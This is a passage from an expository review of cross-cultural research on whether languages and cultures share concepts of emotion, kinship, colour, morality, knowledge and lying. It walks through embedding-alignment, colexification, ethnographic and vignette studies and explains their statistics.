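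*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) covered far more languages. It used word lists from 2,474 languages, rather than asking speakers, to see which of 24 emotion concepts share a word. In Persian, *ænduh* means both grief and regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. Jackson and colleagues took this as a sign that Persian speakers consider grief more like regret, and Dargwa speakers consider it more like anxiety. For each of 20 language families, they linked concepts that share words and identified clusters of closely linked emotions.

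They then compared every pair of families with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two ways of grouping the same items agree beyond chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{\text{maximum agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average was 0.09 for emotions, hardly better than chance, and 0.35 for colours by the same method. Language families that are geographically closer had more similar emotion clusters, but distance accounts for only about 7% of the variation (correlation magnitude 0.26).

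Missing data may have lowered the scores, because a language family with few recorded links will have many isolated concepts. Jackson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of families whose groupings were more alike than chance would predict. The average rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. Choosing similar pairs is bound to raise the average, so these figures do not correct the estimate. The number of pairs that qualified for emotions, only 57 of 190, is more informative.

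Even so, a low score is weak evidence that speakers have different concepts. English speakers use the same word for a mother's brother and a father's brother, but can easily tell them apart. Persian speakers may likewise distinguish grief from regret without having separate everyday words for them. The word lists are imperfect too. The psychologist Asifa Majid told Scientific American that linguists in the field may get only approximate translations of emotion words. The comparison with colour helps to rule out a fault in the general method, but it doesn't rule out this translation problem, because colour words are easier to translate by pointing to examples.

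Jackson and colleagues did find one widespread regularity. They asked 200 people online to rate the emotion concepts on six dimensions, then tested which ratings best predicted how the concepts cluster in each language family. The best predictor was valence (how pleasant an emotion is) in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and activation (bodily arousal) in the other six. Languages rarely group pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones, although some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

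*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) seems to contradict this. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues showed 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals and practical jokes to 1,332 people who answered in English, mostly in North America and Europe, and to 61 people in Japan. Participants chose from 34 emotion categories, or rated how pleasant and how arousing the videos were. For many categories, including fear, sadness and amusement, the English and Japanese answers correlated above 0.9. The correlation was only 0.74 for pleasantness and about zero for arousal.

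Cowen and colleagues adjusted these correlations for disagreement within each group, so a figure above 0.9 means that people from different groups agree almost as much as people from the same group, though any two individuals may agree only weakly. For example, if fear ratings correlated on average at 0.30 between two English-language participants, 0.30 between two Japanese participants, and 0.28 between one participant from each group, the adjusted correlation would be 0.28/0.30, or 0.93. Such a figure is good evidence that culture made little difference to which videos people found frightening, but it does not show that individuals share a concept of fear.

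The arousal result is based on less data. Only 118 people rated valence and arousal, and the Japanese participants gave 1,797 of these ratings, fewer than one per video. Other studies have also found differences in arousal between English and Japanese speakers, so the result may well be correct, but the exact figure depends on very few people.

It also need not conflict with Jackson and colleagues' finding. People everywhere may consider fear more agitated than sadness, in which case activation would help predict how languages group emotions, but they could still differ over how agitated a particular video made them. English and Japanese speakers can agree that a funeral is sad even if their languages group sadness with different emotions. The videos were also mostly clear examples, because researchers had found them by searching for phrases and situations connected with the 34 emotions.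 We can't infer from agreement about a funeral that the groups would agree about a less clear case, such as a last day at work.

### Ranking the domains

Jackson and colleagues compared colour and emotion by the same method and found that cultures divide colour much more similarly than emotion. No study has put all four domains on one scale, so any ranking of all four is a matter of judgment.

Cultures seem to share the most structure in how they divide colours and living things, less in kinship, and least in emotions. People with ordinary colour vision see roughly the same colours as alike, and Americans and Peruvians group birds similarly even when only one of the groups has seen the birds before. English speakers agree on how their own kin terms relate to one another, and languages everywhere use the same few distinctions, such as generation, sex and age, but combine them differently.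 The division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions is widespread, and English and Japanese speakers arrange common emotion terms alike, but the finer groupings in word lists vary a great deal.

Cultures agree most on where to draw boundaries between living things at the level of robins and oaks, though not at the level of birds and trees. Colour comes second, because languages have similar best examples but different numbers of colour words and somewhat different boundaries between them. Kinship comes third, and is further behind on boundaries than on structure, because a Hawaiian speaker's word for "father" includes men whom an English speaker would never call that. Emotion is probably last, but its place is the least certain because studies have hardly tested borderline cases. Differences in kin terms are at least easy to discover, since a Hindi speaker can list exactly which uncles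 *māmā* covers, while a Persian speaker has no such list of the situations that count as *ænduh*.

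## How similar are whole vocabularies across languages?

Word embeddings let researchers use a single method to compare a thousand or more words at once, across many domains. The results seem to contradict the ranking above, because kinship words score among the most similar across languages, well above animal and plant names.

### Comparing words by their neighbours

A program can learn an embedding, or list of numbers, for each word from the words that tend to appear around it in a large body of text. "Dog" and "cat" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings end up close together. But the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. If one program learns from English and another from French, comparing the first number for "dog" with the first number for *chien* is meaningless. Researchers therefore choose a set of anchor words with translations in both languages, measure how close each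 word is to the anchors in its own language, and compare the results.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) give the example of "beautiful" and the French *beau* in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is near 1 for words with very similar contexts and near 0 for unrelated words.

| Anchor | Similarity to "beautiful" | Similarity to *beau* |
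|---|---|---|
| colourful / *multicolore* | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| love / *aimer* | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| delicate / *fin* | 0.51 | 0.20 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.16. Correlation depends on whether the figures rise and fall together, so it would have been 1 if every French figure had been exactly 0.2 below the English one. The actual study used the 100 words closest to the English word as anchors. Thompson and colleagues then repeated the calculation from the French side, with the words closest to *beau*, and averaged the two correlations.

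They did this for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from 10 language families, with embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia. The translations came from NorthEuraLex, a word list that linguists compiled from dictionaries. Numbers, words for time and common kin terms aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "water" 0.28. "Move" scored 0.14, while "feather" and "branch" both scored 0.12.

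These scores are higher than they look, because even English compared with English averaged only 0.53 when Thompson and colleagues used embeddings from two different collections of text. "Thirty" scored 0.98 and "rustle" scored 0. A low score can therefore reflect unstable embeddings rather than a difference between languages. But instability cannot fully explain the low scores, because words aligned better between languages that are related, geographically close or spoken by people with similar cultures. Together, these factors accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment.

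The scores are more reliable for domains than for single words. They correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 Dutch and English translations are in meaning, and at 0.60 after averaging within domains. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (Karidi, Grossman and Abend) later compared 16 languages using several versions of the method. The versions' scores correlated with each other at only about 0.5 for individual words, but at up to 0.93 for domains.

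Thompson and colleagues think that numbers and kin terms align well because they belong to tightly organised systems. English and Spanish both count in tens, so "five" is related to "ten" in the same way as *cinco* is to *diez*. Irregular Danish numbers, such as *halvfjerds* (70), which comes from three and a half times twenty, align slightly less well than other Danish numbers. Kin terms vary along a few dimensions such as sex and generation, while "feather" and "rustle" belong to no comparable system.

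### How can kin terms match if their boundaries differ?

Kin terms are among the best-aligned words, even though Hindi has separate words for different kinds of uncle. This is possible because the anchor method measures how similar a word is to other words, not exactly which people or things it covers. A father's brother is an uncle but not a *māmā* (mother's brother), yet the two words will align well if both are close to the words for aunt, brother and mother, and far from the words for bread and stone.

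The method may also exaggerate how similarly languages arrange their kin terms. By Karidi and colleagues' count, NorthEuraLex has only 26 kinship words, so at least 75 of the 100 anchors for "aunt" must come from other domains. Suppose that in two languages the other 25 kin terms have an average similarity to "aunt" of 0.7 and the remaining 75 anchors average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. Even if the similarities within each group are uncorrelated between the two languages, the correlation across all 100 anchors will be 0.75, because kin terms are closer to "aunt" than the other words are in both languages. A high score is good evidence that kin terms form a distinct group in both languages, but weaker evidence that the group has the same internal structure.

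Karidi and colleagues tested whether alignment reflects boundaries, using kinship vocabulary data from *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022). The data record 37,370 gaps across 699 languages, where a gap is a kinship concept that a language has no word for. Many languages, for instance, have no general word for "cousin" but several words that distinguish cousins by sex, age or side of the family. If alignment reflects boundaries, languages with the same gaps should have better-aligned kin terms. In their introduction, Karidi and colleagues report that this was true for newer embeddings, which take into account the sentence around a word, but not for the older type that Thompson and colleagues used. Their discussion, however, describes the newer embeddings' advantage as slight.

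Animal names have the opposite problem, because their neighbours depend on what people do with the animals as well as how they classify them. The neighbours of "pig" in English and German include "butter" and "salt", while in Arabic they are all animals, perhaps because Islam forbids pork. English and Arabic speakers could still agree about which animals are pigs and which other animals resemble them. So a low score for animal words doesn't contradict Boster's finding that Americans and Peruvians group birds alike.

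### Within domains and between them

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) asked in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* whether languages differ more in how they relate word meanings within domains or between them. For example, two languages might agree on how "earth" relates to "sun" but differ in how closely they associate astronomy with religion.

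Besides Wikipedia in 35 languages, the researchers used 38,500 English essays that native speakers of those languages wrote for a test for foreign learners. Each essay answered one of 28 prompts, so the subject matter varied less than in Wikipedia, and the researchers didn't have to translate anything because all the essays were in English. They trained separate embeddings on the essays from each language group. Any differences between the embeddings would then be what they call "semantic accents", associations that people carry over from their native language.

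Lewis and colleagues sorted the words into ten clusters, measured the distance between each pair of words, and correlated the distances across languages. The correlations were higher for words in the same cluster than for words in different clusters, by 0.058 in the essays and 0.038 in Wikipedia. The researchers describe the variation between domains as substantially greater than the variation within them. The differences in correlation are highly statistically significant but small, although they grew when the researchers used more and narrower clusters. The differences also concern associations and metaphors more than which things a word refers to. For example, a writer who links the stars with the gods may still use "stars" for the same objects as a writer who doesn't.

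Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete words vary less across languages than abstract ones. They divided words into ten bands by concreteness, and the correlation between a band's concreteness and its similarity across languages was 0.78 in the essays and 0.82 in Wikipedia. Because these correlations are based on ten averages, they indicate a steady trend across the bands but don't establish a strong effect on individual words.

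Thompson and colleagues had found no such relationship, and the choice of words may explain why. About a tenth of the NorthEuraLex list consists of words for time and quantity, which are mostly abstract but align very well. Lewis and colleagues sampled 10,000 words from across the vocabulary and compared all of them with one another, not just with their nearest neighbours. Words like "injustice" are abstract but lack the tidy structure of numbers, so the trend Lewis and colleagues found is probably the better guide to them.

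### Thirteen dimensions from neuroscience

Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, tested several sets of anchors on 1,016 concepts in 53 languages. For one set, they chose 122 anchor words to represent 13 dimensions of meaning that neuroscientists have linked to particular brain activity. Seven dimensions concern the senses and movement (colour, shape, taste, smell, sound, touch and bodily motion), and the other six are time, space, number, thought, emotion and social life. A word's score on each dimension is its average similarity to that dimension's anchors. For example, "rose" might score high on colour and smell and low on number.

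They report the average similarity between languages after a standard transformation of each correlation *r*:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

This stretches high correlations, so their figure of 0.63 for the 13 dimensions is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of 0.56.

| Anchors | Reported average (*z*) | Equivalent correlation (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 dimensions from neuroscience | 0.63 | 0.56 |
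| All the other words in the list | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 100 common features, such as "red" | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The first figure is higher partly because the dimensions are coarse. In two languages, "rose" may be more closely related to colour than to number, but closer to "thorn" in one and to "wedding" in the other. Averaging several anchors also reduces the effect of single words' quirks. To check whether coarseness explained the whole result, Fu and colleagues grouped randomly chosen words into 13 artificial dimensions, 10,000 times. Only about 0.5% of these groupings gave similarities as high as those from the neuroscience dimensions, which is good evidence that the neuroscience dimensions capture something languages share. But the test does not show how much of the gap between 0.56 and 0.32 comes from the choice of dimensions and how much from averaging.

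The table also seems to conflict with Lewis and colleagues, because the correlation was higher with all the words than with only a word's neighbours. But Lewis and colleagues left out words from the same domain in their comparison between domains, while Fu and colleagues included near and distant words together. Speakers of almost any two languages will treat "dog" as closer to "cat" than to "Tuesday", and adding easy comparisons like this raises the correlation. The same effect inflates the scores of kin terms.

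### Does 66% mean that people share two thirds of a concept?

Fu and colleagues also asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic words on the 13 dimensions. By their analysis, 65.78% of the variance in the ratings was shared by everyone, only 4.20% was specific to a language, and the remaining variance, about 30%, was neither.

Each person rated each word only once on each dimension, so the 30% could reflect differences between individuals, inconsistency in their ratings, or both. Fu and colleagues call it "individual errors". If it were entirely differences between individuals, those would be about seven times as large as the differences between languages. Marti and colleagues asked every question twice, so they could partly separate individual differences from inconsistency.

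The researchers also excluded 19 of the original 272 participants because their ratings correlated below 0.5 with the average for their own language. This helps remove careless raters but could also remove people with unusual concepts. Including everyone gave similar results. The ratings are also coarse, since hardly anyone will deny that "red" has to do with colour. The words came from the Swadesh list, a set of basic meanings for which most languages have a word, so the 66% doesn't necessarily apply to vocabulary in general. Still, the ratings suggest that a person's language makes little difference to how they place basic words on these broad dimensions.

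### What people write about

Embeddings also depend on the topics in the text they come from. If one language's Wikipedia has many articles on dog breeds and another's has many on rabies, "dog" will have different neighbours in the two languages even if their speakers have the same concept. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) warns of this problem with online text. Lewis and colleagues' essay prompts reduce it but can't remove it, because students in Cairo and Seoul who write about food will mention different dishes.

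Translated text can also make languages look more similar than they are. Thompson and colleagues repeated their analysis with film subtitles and got much the same results, so the findings do not depend on encyclopaedia articles. But many subtitles are translations of the same films, and many Wikipedia articles are translated from other languages.

Low scores may also partly reflect small or crude models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared newer language models that had each learned from a single language. The larger the models and the more data they had, the more similarly they represented sentences with the same meaning. The similarity was also greater for closely related languages, so better models do not necessarily eliminate the differences between languages.

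Embeddings also need a lot of text, which most of the world's languages don't have. NorthEuraLex was designed for the languages of northern Eurasia, and the 53 languages in Fu and colleagues' main analysis are all Eurasian. Their speakers have all experienced some modernisation, which the researchers acknowledge may hide cultural differences. This may help explain why Fu and colleagues found climate to be the best predictor of differences between languages, with no clear separate effect of culture, while Thompson and colleagues found that culture mattered even after controlling for geography and language history.

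### When sun and moon share a word

Researchers can use dictionaries to compare vocabularies without large collections of text. In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015) chose 81 languages from many families and regions, and 22 meanings such as sun, water and stone. They looked up the word for each meaning in each language, then everything else that word could mean. In Lakhota, *wi* means both sun and moon, so Lakhota contributes a link between the two. Jackson and colleagues later applied the same idea to emotions.

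The links formed three clusters. One contained meanings related to water, and another linked stone with mountain. The third, looser cluster joined earth and sky with wind, fire, day and year. To see whether the pattern was universal, Youn and colleagues grouped the languages by region, climate and whether they had a literary tradition, and built a tree of the meanings for each group. For every set of three meanings, they then checked whether two trees agreed on which pair was closest, much as in a triad test.

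The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of these sets. Randomly shuffled trees would disagree on about 67%, since they have a one in three chance of agreeing, so the two regions share some structure. Random samples of languages disagreed at least as much as the two regions did, so the test would probably miss all but very large effects of culture. The comparison therefore doesn't support the conclusion Youn and colleagues drew from it, that culture and environment have little effect.

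Lewis and colleagues remeasured the same 22 words with embeddings from Wikipedia. For 20 of them, the distances to the other words were more alike in languages spoken closer together. Thompson and colleagues also found no significant link with culture when they measured alignment by shared words, which suggests the two methods measure different things. A dictionary records that a word has two meanings, but usually not how often people use each one. Shared words were also a much worse predictor of people's Dutch–English similarity ratings than embeddings were. But in *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026), embeddings built from patterns of shared words helped predict which words people consider similar.

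Dictionaries also cover languages that embeddings cannot. Fu and colleagues used their 13 dimensions, measured in Eurasian languages, to predict which meanings share a word in 1,813 languages from other parts of the world. The dimensions predicted this better than nearly all sets of random anchors, so at least some of the structure they capture extends beyond Eurasia.

A larger collection, from *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* (Liang, Xu and Ran, 2024), covers 60 basic words in 61 languages and includes both common and rare extensions of meaning. The word for "foot" can also mean the leg or the sole in 32 of the languages, and "head" can mean the top of something in 18. But the word for "water" can mean perfume in German, and the word for "earth" can mean opium in Chinese. Because the researchers left out meanings that require knowledge of a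 particular culture, their collection can't show what proportion of extensions of meaning is shared.

Speakers of different languages may not group basic meanings into the same larger categories, even where their languages connect those meanings in similar ways. *Conceptualisations of landscape differ across European languages* reports a free-listing study in which people listed fewer examples of "landscape" than of any other category, and agreed less about them. Mountains, rivers, sky and cows appeared on the lists, but the typical answers and the connections between them differed between languages.

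## Are moral concepts and concepts of knowledge and honesty shared?

Embeddings and dictionaries can show which meanings people associate, but not which acts they call wrong, harmful, unfair or dishonest. People use these words to write laws, professional codes and rules for AI systems, so disagreement about what they cover matters more than disagreement about what "landscape" covers. Researchers have compared such concepts across cultures mainly by searching anthropologists' accounts of many societies, or by telling people in different places the same story and asking for their judgment about what happened.

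### Seven goods in 60 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour, from helping kin to respecting property. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs, mostly written by anthropologists, about the ethics and norms of 60 societies from all regions of the world. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

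In 961 of 962 such observations, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuukese approved of respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies in which the researchers found approval (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
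| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The researchers found more of the seven goods in societies that anthropologists had written more about (a correlation of 0.43), so many of the missing goods probably went unrecorded. A good's absence from the records doesn't mean that the society disapproved of it.

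This is good evidence that few if any societies condemn these behaviours in general, though the coding rules, which counted a mere mention of "property rights" as approval, favoured a positive result. It is weaker evidence that people share the concepts. "Property" is the anthropologist's word, and Curry and colleagues note that societies differed considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own one another. Two societies that both condemn theft could therefore disagree about whether helping a slave to escape is theft.

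The researchers also could not measure from the records how strongly people held each value. They had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse. That would be a difference in values, and people could differ in this way while agreeing completely about who is family and what counts as helping them.

The list does not include harm. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom suggests that anyone who punched a stranger in the face would have a lot to answer for in any community. He thinks the wrongness of such harm may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property, but he offers this as an intuition, not a finding.

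### Three coders and one word

The coders often disagreed about which paragraphs involved dividing disputed resources, a category the researchers also called fairness. Curry and Mullins coded every paragraph, and a third person, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. All three found fairness in 22 paragraphs. Curry and Mullins found it in another 37 where the third coder did not, and the third coder found it in 148 where they did not.

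They still gave the same verdict on 87% of the paragraphs, but only because most of the paragraphs had nothing to do with fairness. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, 0.870, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if both sides had placed their labels at random, 0.849. Kappa is 0.021/0.151, or 0.14, compared with 0.75 for property.

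The third coder had counted praise for sharing in general, while Curry and Mullins counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. All three had the same written instructions but applied two variants of fairness, and the figure of nine societies depends on the narrower one. Even where an ethnographer reports a local term, the translation doesn't fully specify the concept. The Kapauku of New Guinea have an idea of justice called *uta-uta*, "half-half", which their ethnographer considered very close to equity. A reader still can't tell whether a Kapauku would call an equal split fair if one person had done all the work. The survey shows that people in several regions approve of dividing things to avoid a fight, but it can't establish whether they share a concept of fairness.

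### The man who poisoned the well

Telling everyone the same story gives researchers more control. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale communities, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine. Each person heard four stories, in which a man struck someone, took another person's bag, poisoned a well or ate forbidden food. The versions varied in whether he acted on purpose or by accident, or in whether he had a motive or a reason not to do it. People rated how bad the act was, how much he deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

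Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. For example, if a third of people would call an accident "very bad", about 71% would call the same act "very bad" if it were done on purpose. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa Island in Fiji, even though in one of the stories a man poisoned a well because he thought the insecticide was safe.

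Another set of stories varied a man's reasons for hitting someone. Self-defence and needing to reach a bucket to put out a fire both excused him, at least partly, in all ten societies. Wrongly thinking he was breaking up a fight largely excused him in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. Sincerely believing that it is good to hit weak people to toughen them up did not excuse him in any society.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that people in every society take reasons for action into account, but to very different degrees. Five years later, Barrett and Saxe argued in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) that most of the variation is between situations rather than cultures. In many parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest causes crop failures and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people distinguish carefully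 between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. Americans also ignore intentions in some cases. Their law makes the owner of a wild animal liable for any injury it causes, and Americans with no legal training tend to disregard intentions when judging someone for speeding.

These examples are convincing, but the accompanying statistical argument is not. Barrett and Saxe point out that the interaction between story and society was about twice as large as the interaction between intent and society in the 2016 data. But the interaction between story and society measures how harshly each society judges each kind of act, whether or not the man intended it. A better comparison is how much the effect of intent varied in the same study between societies (an estimated variance of 0.26), between stories (0.25) and between particular combinations of the two (0.23). Culture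 and situation therefore seem to matter about equally. The result for any one story in any one society is uncertain, because only about 16 people there heard each version.

The food taboo may also be less special than it looks. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a recent review, reports that when newer studies gave people equally clear information about intent, intent mattered as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones, even in Iran, where purity is an important moral value. Psychologists used to think that people gave intent little weight when judging disgusting acts.

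### Concepts, beliefs or values?

Suppose a woman on Yasawa condemns the man who thought the insecticide was safe, and a woman in Los Angeles forgives him. They may have different beliefs. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who rely on scarce water may think it dangerous to put anything into a shared supply, which would make his mistake look reckless. The women may instead have different values, if one cares more about making amends to the village and the other about what the man deserves. Or they may have different concepts of wrongdoing, only one of which includes intention.

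Barrett and colleagues asked people how intentional each act was and how badly it affected the victim. The answers can show whether someone misunderstood the story or thought the harm was greater. But the researchers did not ask whether the man in the story should have been more careful, or what people wanted punishment to achieve. The study can show how much intent changes people's verdicts in each society, but not why it changes them less in some societies.

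Asking whether an act was intentional is not a neutral check either. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people said that someone had intentionally caused a harmful side effect, but did not say the same of a helpful one. Disapproval seems to influence what people call intentional, just as Carla's sympathy for Nora may influence what she calls dishonest.

The verdicts on self-defence and the fire are weaker evidence than they seem that Yasawans consider a person's mental state, because any bystander can see an attacker or a fire. Yasawans rejected the excuse of a mistaken belief about a fight, which existed only in the man's head. This fits a norm that anthropologists have reported from many Pacific societies, that one cannot or should not guess at other people's thoughts.

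Rita McNamara and colleagues studied this norm directly in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (2019). They compared indigenous iTaukei Fijians on Yasawa, who have the norm, with Indo-Fijians, who do not, and with North Americans. A co-author explains in Medical Xpress' *An accident?* (2019) that comparing two groups of Fijians helps rule out the country's government and legal system as causes. The iTaukei judged accidental harms more harshly than the other groups did. In one experiment, the researchers first drew people's attention to either thoughts or actions. The focus on thoughts influenced the iTaukei more than it did the other groups.

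People without a concept of intention could hardly have responded that way. The iTaukei probably have the concept but do not normally think it proper or useful to apply it when judging others. McNamara and colleagues could therefore distinguish having a concept from using it, which was not possible with the stories about the well and the bag.

The wording of a question can also create a false difference between cultures. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the person who did it wanted and believed, but give more weight to the outcome when they decide on blame and punishment. If a translator used a word closer to "punishable" for "wrong", speakers of that language would seem to care less about intentions. This was probably not the main problem in the ten-society study, because people's ratings of badness, punishment and reputation closely tracked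 one another.

Surveys of values are weaker evidence about concepts than any of these experiments. *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation* (2025) compared people in China and the United States and found that those with more collectivist values were more willing both to punish a wrongdoer and to compensate the victim. But two people can agree that a victim has suffered a harm and still disagree about what bystanders should do. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* (2024) draws partly on moral judgments from 6,665 people at universities in 35 countries. If people in unequal countries judge misconduct more severely, they may count more acts as wrong or mind the same wrongs more. A rating scale alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

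### Did Paul know that his wife was in hospital?

Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is hours late coming home. He calls a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul believes with good reason that his wife is in hospital, and he is right, but only by luck. Most philosophers since Gettier would say that he does not know it.

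Machery, Stich and colleagues, in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, presented this story to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. They analysed the answers of 2,230 adults, leaving out anyone who had misunderstood the story or thought Paul's belief unjustified. Since "know" can also mean "feel certain", they asked about knowledge twice. The second time, people chose whether Paul knew or only thought he knew.

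This design comes closer to isolating concepts than the moral studies. The story states the facts and nobody in it is to blame, and the researchers excluded people who disputed Paul's reasons. If two people still disagree about whether Paul knew, they probably differ in what they require for knowledge, or in the words they have for it.

Participants at 14 of the other 23 sites were reliably more likely than those in France to deny that Paul knew. The odds in the United Kingdom were 3.7 times the French odds, so if half of the French participants had denied it, about 79% of similar British participants would have done so. But some sites recruited students who filled in paper forms, and others paid people to answer online, so not all of this variation is due to culture or language. People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking had about twice the odds of denying that Paul knew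 as those who got every question wrong.

*Registered Replication Report* (2024) describes a larger test with 4,724 people in 19 regions and three stories. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to say that someone knew something in ordinary cases of justified true belief as in cases where the person was right by luck. The effect varied by story and was smallest for the one the researchers took from an earlier American experiment. Many people in many places evidently distinguish knowing something from being right by luck, though the details of the case make a large difference.

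Earlier, Machery and colleagues found similar verdicts in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, but they warned philosophers not to conclude that the concept of knowledge is universal. People who agree about Paul may still think of knowledge differently. Japanese, for example, has two common verbs that translate "know", *shitte-iru* and *wakatte-iru*, and the second can also mean "understand". English and Japanese speakers might agree about Paul but disagree about whether a pupil knows a formula she can recite but doesn't understand. Still, of the concepts in this section, knowledge has the best evidence of a shared boundary, at least for one kind of case.

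### Lies and misleading truths

The Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea say that nobody can know another person's mind, and in disputes they argue that only God knows why someone did wrong. Lying depends on what the speaker believes, yet according to Barrett and Saxe, Ku Waru parents and children mention lying and deceit much more often than comparable North American families do. If minds are hidden, people have more reason to be wary of what others say about their own thoughts.

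People who are equally wary of lies may still classify different statements as lies. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave English speakers short stories and asked whether the characters had lied. The answers depended most on whether the character believed the statement was false, and less on whether it actually was false. The anthropologist Eve Danziger later reported that Mopan Maya speakers in Belize will call a false statement a lie even if the speaker believed it. If so, when a man gives a traveller the wrong time for the bus because he misremembered the timetable, Mopan speakers would say he lied, while English speakers would say he made a mistake. This resembles the disagreement about the well, but here the man's state of mind affects whether the word applies at all, so it looks more like a difference in concepts.

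Statements that are true but misleading are another contested case. If Nora had told her host that she had never tasted a soup like it, she would have misled him without saying anything false. Some people would call that a lie, and others tact. Evidence from English and Mopan can't show how far people elsewhere agree about such cases, and Curry and colleagues list honesty among the subjects their survey did not test. It is too early to say whether cultures share a concept of lying, but anyone building a deception detector has to decide whether it should flag Nora's remark.

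### The widening of "harm"

The boundary of a concept can also move within one language. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" to argue that psychologists had gradually extended concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma to milder cases and to new kinds of case. "Bullying" once referred mainly to repeated aggression between schoolchildren, and now also covers mistreatment of adults at work. *From Text to Thought* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2021) cites research that used word embeddings to track the expansion of the concept of harm through the twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

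Embeddings are only indirect evidence of such a change. "Harm" could appear near new words because people now count more things as harm, or because they now write more about things they would always have counted as harm. To tell the difference, a researcher would need people's judgments of the same cases, collected decades apart.

Some current disagreements seem to arise because a concept's boundary has moved for some people but not for others. Barrett and Saxe mention remarks that Americans call microaggressions, such as a clumsy compliment that offends someone. Some people think good intentions excuse the speaker, while others think everyone has a duty to learn which remarks hurt people and to avoid them. The two sides may disagree about how much such remarks hurt, who should take the trouble to prevent the hurt, or whether it counts as harm at all.

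Cross-cultural research has mostly studied harms that nobody disputes. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. Both groups were more willing to do so by flipping a switch than by pushing someone off a bridge. That is a real similarity in how they respond to harm, but death and serious illness are harms under anyone's concept. There is too little evidence to say whether people in different cultures would agree on whether insults, losing customers or withholding bad news from a patient count as harms.

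### A common core, or concepts that resist translation?

Many of these results fit the view that people everywhere have much the same moral concepts but weight them differently. Kupfer and colleagues describe cultural differences in how people use intentions as the "tuning of a shared moral architecture". Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016) makes a similar point about the ten-society study: a tendency to consider intentions can be universal and still take different forms in different places.

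But researchers could hardly have found anything else with these methods, because they began with concepts they already had, such as theft, self-defence and the English "know", and looked for them elsewhere. A moral concept with no English counterpart would not have been among the seven goods or in any of the stories. The comparison of English and Japanese emotion words had the same limitation.

*Safuu*, a concept of the Borana Oromo of Ethiopia and Kenya, may be an example. English accounts usually explain it as a moral order that connects people, nature and God, together with the respect and restraint that preserve it. In *The relational ground of emotion*, Yardımcı (2026) cites *safuu* as a challenge to the theory that all humans share a few basic emotions. Yardımcı argues more broadly that psychologists assume emotions belong to individuals, whereas in some African communities they belong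 first to a network of relationships, as in the Ubuntu principle that "a person is a person through other persons". If Borana speakers also understand wrongdoing in terms of relationships, an English speaker who asks what one individual did to another may miss part of what they are judging.

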